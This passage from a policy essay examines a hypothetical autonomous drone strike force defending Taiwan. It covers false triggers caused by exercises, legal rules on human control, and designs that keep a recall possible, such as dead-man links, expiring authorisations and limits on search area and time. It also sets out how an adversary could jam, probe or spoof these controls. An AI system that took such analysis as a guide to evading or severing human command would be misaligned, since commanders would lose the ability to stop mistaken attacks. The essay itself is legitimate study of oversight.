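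Forty landing ships past the midpoint would be far more unusual than a few aircraft, but China could test this trigger too. It might send ten landing ships across one year and twenty the next, and watch how the drones moved. If the Americans made the trigger less sensitive to avoid an accident, China could get further into a real attack before the drones struck, but if they left it alone, a slightly larger exercise could start a war.

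The Washington Times notes that China could also carry troops in civilian ferries. A strike system might miss part of an invasion unless its trigger included ferries, but it could then misidentify ordinary traffic as landing ships.

Moving the line closer to Taiwan would make a false trigger less likely, because fewer exercises would come that close. It would also leave less time, since ships at 15 knots cover the last 24 nautical miles in about 96 minutes and the last 12 in 48. The force would be less useful against an invasion, because some of the drones might not reach their targets before the landing began. A president would also have less time to recall a mistaken strike. In the earlier formula, a later trigger weakens the case for a recall because it lowers both *f*, the rate of false triggers, and *r*, the chance that a recall works in time.

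McKinney gives a different reason to wait. He thinks that if China did not know whether the United States would fight, it might load 30,000 soldiers onto ships and send them into the strait without first attacking American forces. The United States could then decide to sink them. If China were nearly certain that the Americans would fight, he expects it would strike their bases, aircraft and ships first. A force certain to attack at the line would give China a strong reason to destroy it before any landing ship sailed. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, objected that certainty about an American response might also stop the ships from sailing at all, which is the usual argument for a binding threat.

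A trigger that responds only to landing ships would also miss a blockade, the operation China rehearses most around Taiwan. A system designed to stop a blockade would have to react to warships surrounding the island, and Chinese warships also surround it in these exercises.

### Announcing exercises in advance

Governments can reduce the danger by telling each other about exercises beforehand. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act called for European and North American states to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops. The Vienna Document, last updated in 2011, generally requires 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops and lets other states send observers to those with at least 13,000. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other notice of one major exercise with strategic bombers each year.

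These rules do not cover the Taiwan Strait. A 2014 memorandum between the American and Chinese defence ministries provides for voluntary notice of some military activities, but does not oblige China to announce exercises around Taiwan. Beijing usually announced and named its large exercises, though often only as they were starting. But it sent about 90 ships to the region without an announcement in December 2024, and its silence in autumn 2026 shows how easily it can stop announcing them.

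An attacker can also use an announced exercise as cover for an attack. If the drones ignored ships in an exercise zone on the announced dates, China could invade on those dates. Russia said that its forces in Belarus in February 2022 would stay below the Vienna Document's limits, while NATO estimated that Russia had about 30,000 troops there. Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain its build-up and received no answer.

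If an attacker is as likely to announce an exercise before an invasion as before a real exercise, the announcement doesn't help the defender tell which is coming. Notice is more useful when it includes a commitment that others can check and that would hinder an attack. For example, China could agree to keep landing ships in port or to let foreign observers inspect them for ammunition. If it broke such a promise, the United States would have warning before the fleet reached the strait.

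Even a truthful notice of an exercise can fail to reach the right people. In January 1995 Russian radar detected a rocket rising off Norway that resembled an American missile launched from a submarine. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was active before his officers concluded that the rocket posed no threat. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, and Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew. If notice of a Chinese exercise near Taiwan were mislaid in the same way, an officer might find it a few minutes after the drones had begun to attack and be unable to relay it to them because contact had been cut.

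## Rules and designs that keep a human able to stop the strike

An order to stop could still save most of a fleet after a mistaken attack has begun, but no treaty or American statute expressly requires conventional weapons to accept such an order. Several rules come close to requiring this, and lawyers could use some of them to challenge a weapon that cuts contact with its commanders, but each has a gap.

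### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. Its central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what level is appropriate or when the judgement must be made. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) notes that the directive does not require a human in the loop or on the loop, although some people think human control is meaningful only if a person can deactivate the weapon at any step. A commander who carefully chose the Taiwan force's trigger condition could claim to have exercised the necessary judgement on the day of deployment.

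The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input". A weapon that had cut contact could not seek input, but it could still comply by ending its attack when the time ran out. The rule therefore prohibits open-ended strikes more clearly than it prohibits cutting contact.

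Another provision of the 2012 text deals with "degraded or lost communications". Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets a human has selected, and the provision forbids those on uncrewed craft to start choosing their own if the link fails. It would not apply to the Taiwan force, which would choose its own targets from the start. It also does not cover weapons that ignore messages they receive.

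In January 2023 the Pentagon replaced the directive. The new version kept the standard of human judgement and required weapons to operate within an intended geographic area as well as an intended time. It also added the department's 2020 principles on AI, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. That principle is the hardest part of the directive to reconcile with a system that cuts contact with its commanders. An automatic shut-off would not be enough, because nothing would trigger it if the software mistook an exercise for an invasion.

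Under both versions, senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Both versions exclude mines, so the smart mines that the Belfer Center thinks Washington might lay in a blockade of Taiwan could fall outside the directive, even if they did much the same job as a drone waiting for a target.

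In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again, so that AI systems would respect the chain of command, and required annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text appears to have become public by late November. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promised that AI systems in service would be "robust, steerable, controllable", which is hard to reconcile with a weapon that does not accept orders.

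Other Pentagon guidance leans towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 targeting doctrine stating that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Neither statement specifies whether a human must be able to stop an attack after it begins.

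### Promises about nuclear weapons and a treaty about mines

The United States launched a Political Declaration on the military use of AI in February 2023 and published the final text that November. Governments that endorse it agree to have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but the declaration is not legally binding. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The February draft called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text left out this provision.

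In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The act attaches no penalty to this policy. A White House framework of October 2024 had gone further by prohibiting agencies from using AI to remove humans from critical steps in nuclear decisions. But Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that a June 2026 memorandum replaced the Biden-era memorandum behind that framework, along with its associated guidance.

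According to the White House, President Biden and President Xi affirmed in Peru in November 2024 that humans need to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes their statement more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The White House version would still allow AI to analyse warnings, and neither version covers conventional drones.

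The U.S. Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 leaves it to the president and Congress to determine the "appropriate action" if the island is in danger. An automatic strike would take the decision about the first attack away from them. Supporters could answer that Congress had already made that decision by funding the force. American courts seldom rule on such disputes.

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 is the closest thing in treaty law to a ban on weapons that cut contact with their commanders. Drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War had kept sinking ships after the fighting ended, and China's delegates told the conference that the mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese people. The convention bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them. Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes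 must become harmless once they have missed.

The 1907 Hague Convention VIII requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. This limit does not cover a drone that recognises ships with cameras, because it is not a contact mine. The convention also applies only if every state in the war has joined it.

| Rule | Legally binding? | Covers conventional drones? |
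|---|---|---|
| **Directive 3000.09** | Inside the Pentagon, which can rewrite it | Yes |
| **Political Declaration (2023)** | No | Yes |
| **Defence act for fiscal 2025** | A statement of policy within a law | No, only nuclear weapons |
| **Biden–Xi statement (2024)** | No | No, only nuclear weapons |
| **Taiwan Relations Act (1979)** | Yes | Yes, but it has no rules on weapon design |
| **Hague Convention VIII (1907)** | Yes, for its parties | No, but it covers torpedoes they fire |

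### Self-defence against a fleet that was only training

The United Nations Charter allows a state to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Leys notes that lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike first. Yoram Dinstein read the Charter as excluding preventive force, while Thomas Franck thought it absurd to make a state wait for an attack that might decide the war. Leys adopts a standard from an 1842 letter about the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces had destroyed. Under that standard, the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

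A strike system that cuts contact with its commanders would have difficulty meeting this standard. A fleet at the midpoint of the strait would still be more than two hours from landing, so the United States would have time to deliberate. It could hardly claim otherwise if it had designed its weapons to ignore whatever it decided. The difficulty mostly disappears if China has already fired missiles at Taiwan, because an armed attack is then under way. A strike triggered by shots fired would be easier to justify legally than one triggered by the number of ships.

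The United States would also be defending Taiwan rather than itself. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that a state may defend another only if the victim declares that it is under attack and asks for help. An automatic strike could not wait for a request, so Taiwan would have to make one in advance. China would reject this argument, since it regards Taiwan as Chinese territory and few governments recognise the island as a state.

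If the fleet turned out to be training, Washington would have to argue that it had made an honest mistake, and the law is unsettled on whether that would excuse the strike. In 2003, in a case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice called the test of necessity "strict and objective". On that view a sincere belief is not enough, and the strike would be illegal. Some lawyers would excuse a reasonable mistake, but a court would then ask what the United States had done to check, and its answer would be weak if it had given up its last chance to do so. After the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, Washington claimed self-defence and denied liability, but in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families.

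China might then claim its own right of self-defence. Some lawyers argue that an accidental attack is not legally an armed attack, which would deny China that right. That argument becomes much harder to make while the drones are still sinking ships.

The law also requires a strike that was justified at the start to stop once force is no longer necessary, and it forbids attacks on crews who have surrendered or are shipwrecked. The Belfer Center expects that weapons out of contact will have to apply the laws of war themselves, so their code will contain the Pentagon's interpretation of those laws. A surrender at sea is hard for software to recognise, but a human who hears of it by radio could order the drones to stop.

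Leys found that the 2012 directive did not address the law on starting a war, and neither did the position papers that the United States, Russia and China submitted to the main international talks on autonomous weapons. But he argues that, with the right rules, autonomous weapons could improve legal compliance and prevent unintended escalation. He also thinks military lawyers matter more than people realise, because commanders may decline to activate a system whose first strike would be legally doubtful.

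### Talks in Geneva and between Washington and Beijing

Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

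Under the compromise, a group of government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the experts had already agreed on elements of a text, but not on its legal status. Brazil's ambassador complained that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

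A new treaty might not solve the problem of severed contact. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, which would plausibly include weapons that cut contact with their commanders. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, and in 2021 it proposed that humans be able to intervene and deactivate the others in time. But the convention mainly limits how states fight and what they do to civilians. Warships are lawful targets in wartime, so an agreement written to protect civilians might not cover a mistaken attack on warships that starts a war.

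The United States and China have begun working on ways to warn each other about accidents. At their September 2026 summit, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to finish a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House expected the next exchange on AI by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel is working.

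It is also unclear whether a drone strike would count as an AI incident. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly discussed AI agents breaking into computer systems, and one said the two governments still had to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. A false trigger might belong in the military channel instead. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that American and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication on 2–3 November. According to the same article, Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, during roughly the kind of crisis in which the two sides would need one.

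The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for keeping the technology under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports a new agreement, but BigGo is a news aggregator, so its report is weak evidence of a formal commitment. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes continuing disputes over AI chips and export controls.

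A hotline helps most when the caller can do something about the accident. If the drones had cut contact, the president could use the hotline only to apologise and to tell Beijing how the drones were likely to behave.

### Stopping when the link fails

Even without a treaty, engineers can build a force that a human can stop. They could program each drone to attack only while it keeps receiving messages from its commanders. For example, headquarters could broadcast a short signed message every ten minutes, and a drone that missed six in a row would stop attacking. The drone would not have to reply, so a receive-only link would be enough.

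Suppose the crossing from the midpoint takes two hours, during which 12 messages are sent. If jamming blocked half of the messages at random, a drone would have about a 6 per cent chance of missing six in a row. If it blocked nine in ten, the chance would be about 85 per cent. The force can tolerate a lot of scattered interference, but an hour of continuous jamming would stop every drone.

Like positive control of the nuclear bombers, this protects very well against a false trigger but greatly weakens deterrence, because China could disarm the force by jamming it. China could also destroy the transmitters, so it would have a strong reason to attack American satellites and command posts at the start of a war, which could make the war larger.

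### Authority that expires

A president could instead authorise the force to strike for 48 hours at a time. Each drone would store the signed authorisation and check the expiry time against its own clock. Once the authorisation expired, the drone could still watch ships but not attack them. It would not need GPS to know the time, because an ordinary quartz clock that drifts by one part in a million is wrong by less than a tenth of a second a day.

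Short periods of jamming would no longer matter. China would have to block any renewal from reaching the force until the old authority expired, and only then sail. Two days of heavy jamming would be a warning and give crewed forces time to prepare. China would probably do better to keep its fleet just outside the line and wait for the president to tire of renewing. Each renewal would be a new decision during a crisis, and Beijing could offer talks in return for letting the authority lapse.

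Governments have accepted time limits on weapons that nobody can recall. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which both the United States and China have joined, requires at least 90 per cent of the anti-personnel landmines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. No more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The protocol does not cover anti-ship mines. Engineers could apply the same idea to an autonomous strike by programming the drones to stop after, say, 30 minutes unless somebody extended the attack.

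A short attack might not stop a landing. Pettyjohn and Campbell calculated that 150 weapons attacking without updates would damage about ten ships. If 30 minutes allowed only one such salvo, a determined Chinese leadership might accept the losses, or send decoys first and the landing ships later.

### Limits of area and time

The American military has usually controlled autonomous weapons by limiting where and how long they search. CNAS describes LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon that the Pentagon developed after the 1991 Gulf War. It could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared unintended attacks, especially if the search area or duration grew. A data link would have reduced the danger but added cost and new vulnerabilities.

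The Navy did field the CAPTOR mine, which could wait much longer. It listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. There was no civilian traffic at submarine depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

A simple formula shows why area and time matter so much. If *r* is the number of innocent ships per hour in each unit of area, *A* is the area, *T* is the time and *m* is the chance of mistaking one ship for a target, the expected number of mistakes is

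*r* × *A* × *T* × *m*

Suppose two ships an hour enter each 100 square kilometres, and the software misidentifies one in 1,000. A search of 1,000 square kilometres for 48 hours would produce about one mistaken target. Searches of 100 square kilometres for two hours would produce an average of one mistaken target in every 250 searches.

Near Taiwan, planners could confine the drones to the waters off likely landing beaches, but the drones would then not threaten China's ships for most of the crossing. If China learned the limits on the drones' area and operating time, it could land somewhere else or wait for the time to run out. False GPS signals could also send the drones to search the wrong piece of sea.

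### Switching the force on only in a crisis

The drones could also be kept disarmed most of the year, until the president armed them in response to a warning sign such as troops loading onto ships. Arming them is a much easier decision than starting a war, since the president can reverse it and nobody has died yet. This recovers some of the credibility lost by requiring a human decision. Beijing may doubt that a president would order hundreds of drones to attack, but find it easier to believe that a president would arm them.

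How much this would reduce false triggers depends on their cause. Suppose a force that is always on has a 1 per cent chance of a false trigger each year, half from computer faults spread evenly over the year and half from exercises. If the force is on for only 20 crisis days a year, the risk from faults falls from 0.5 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. But if 80 per cent of the danger from exercises falls within those days, the risk from exercises falls only to 0.4 per cent, for a total of about 0.43 per cent.

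With the earlier values for *r* (the chance that a recall prevents war) and *q* (the chance of war anyway), severing contact would then add about 0.27 percentage points to the yearly risk. That is still more than the 0.18 points it might remove on a generous reading of the British experiments. But in a crisis, war is more likely to happen anyway. If *q* were 0.5 instead of 0.2, severing contact would add about 0.17 points, and the two designs would be almost equally risky. The case for severing contact would therefore be stronger during a severe crisis than all year round.

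This design is weak because it depends on warning. China could disguise the loading as part of an exercise, jam the order that arms the drones, or destroy the drones before the order arrived. If China saw the force switching on, it might also take this as preparation for an American attack and strike first.

### Automatic defence, human approval for wider strikes

Air defences such as Aegis and Patriot can already fire automatically, and CNAS notes that they can quickly return to human control. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defences of this kind from senior review, including those that protect uncrewed vessels. The drones near Taiwan could likewise shoot down incoming missiles and drones without human approval, but would need it for any attack on a crewed ship.

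This would also help a president tell an exercise from an invasion. A fleet in training has no reason to shoot at American drones, so a report that the drones were under fire would be much better evidence of an invasion than a count of ships. China could withhold that evidence by sailing past the drones without firing.

Even automatic defence can start a fight, as an American drone does in Leys's submersible scenario. China might deliberately fly an aircraft close enough to provoke a shot and then blame the United States. It could also use cheap decoys to exhaust the drones' ammunition. Limiting automatic fire to incoming missiles and other munitions would reduce the danger of provocation, but it would leave the drones vulnerable to ramming by ships.

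The main drawback for deterrence is that the president must still approve the most important strike, over a link that China will try to jam. An ally that doubts the American promise to defend it would still face the long-standing problem of depending on the president's decision.

### How much deterrence a combination might keep

These designs can cover some of one another's weaknesses. One possible sequence for the Taiwan force is:

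1. The president arms the drones for 48 hours when an invasion fleet begins to load, and can renew this.
2. The drones attack only landing ships that come within 24 nautical miles of the coast.
3. Jamming does not stop the attack, but a genuine order to stop does.
4. When the 48 hours end, the drones stop unless they have received a renewal.

The president would have hours to cancel the attack before the fleet came that close, and about 96 minutes to stop it afterwards.

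In the game of chicken, China does better by landing only if it thinks the chance that the strike will not go ahead is above about 82 per cent. Suppose Beijing sees a 30 per cent chance that the president never arms the force, a 20 per cent chance that jamming or an early attack defeats it, and a 30 per cent chance that the president recalls it during a real invasion. If these are independent, the chance that the strike goes ahead is

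0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 39%

The chance that it does not is about 61 per cent, so China would not land. But if winning were worth 5 to China instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 60 per cent, and China would narrowly prefer to land. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a force with several human checks could deter a cautious government but fail to deter one that wanted Taiwan badly enough.

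A small change in Beijing's expectations would reverse that second result. If Beijing saw only a 20 per cent chance that the president would fail to arm the force, the probability of a strike would be about 45 per cent, and China would again do better not to attack. The United States could reduce Beijing's doubt by regularly practising the order to arm the drones where Chinese observers could watch, but it has no good way to show them that a recall command does not exist.
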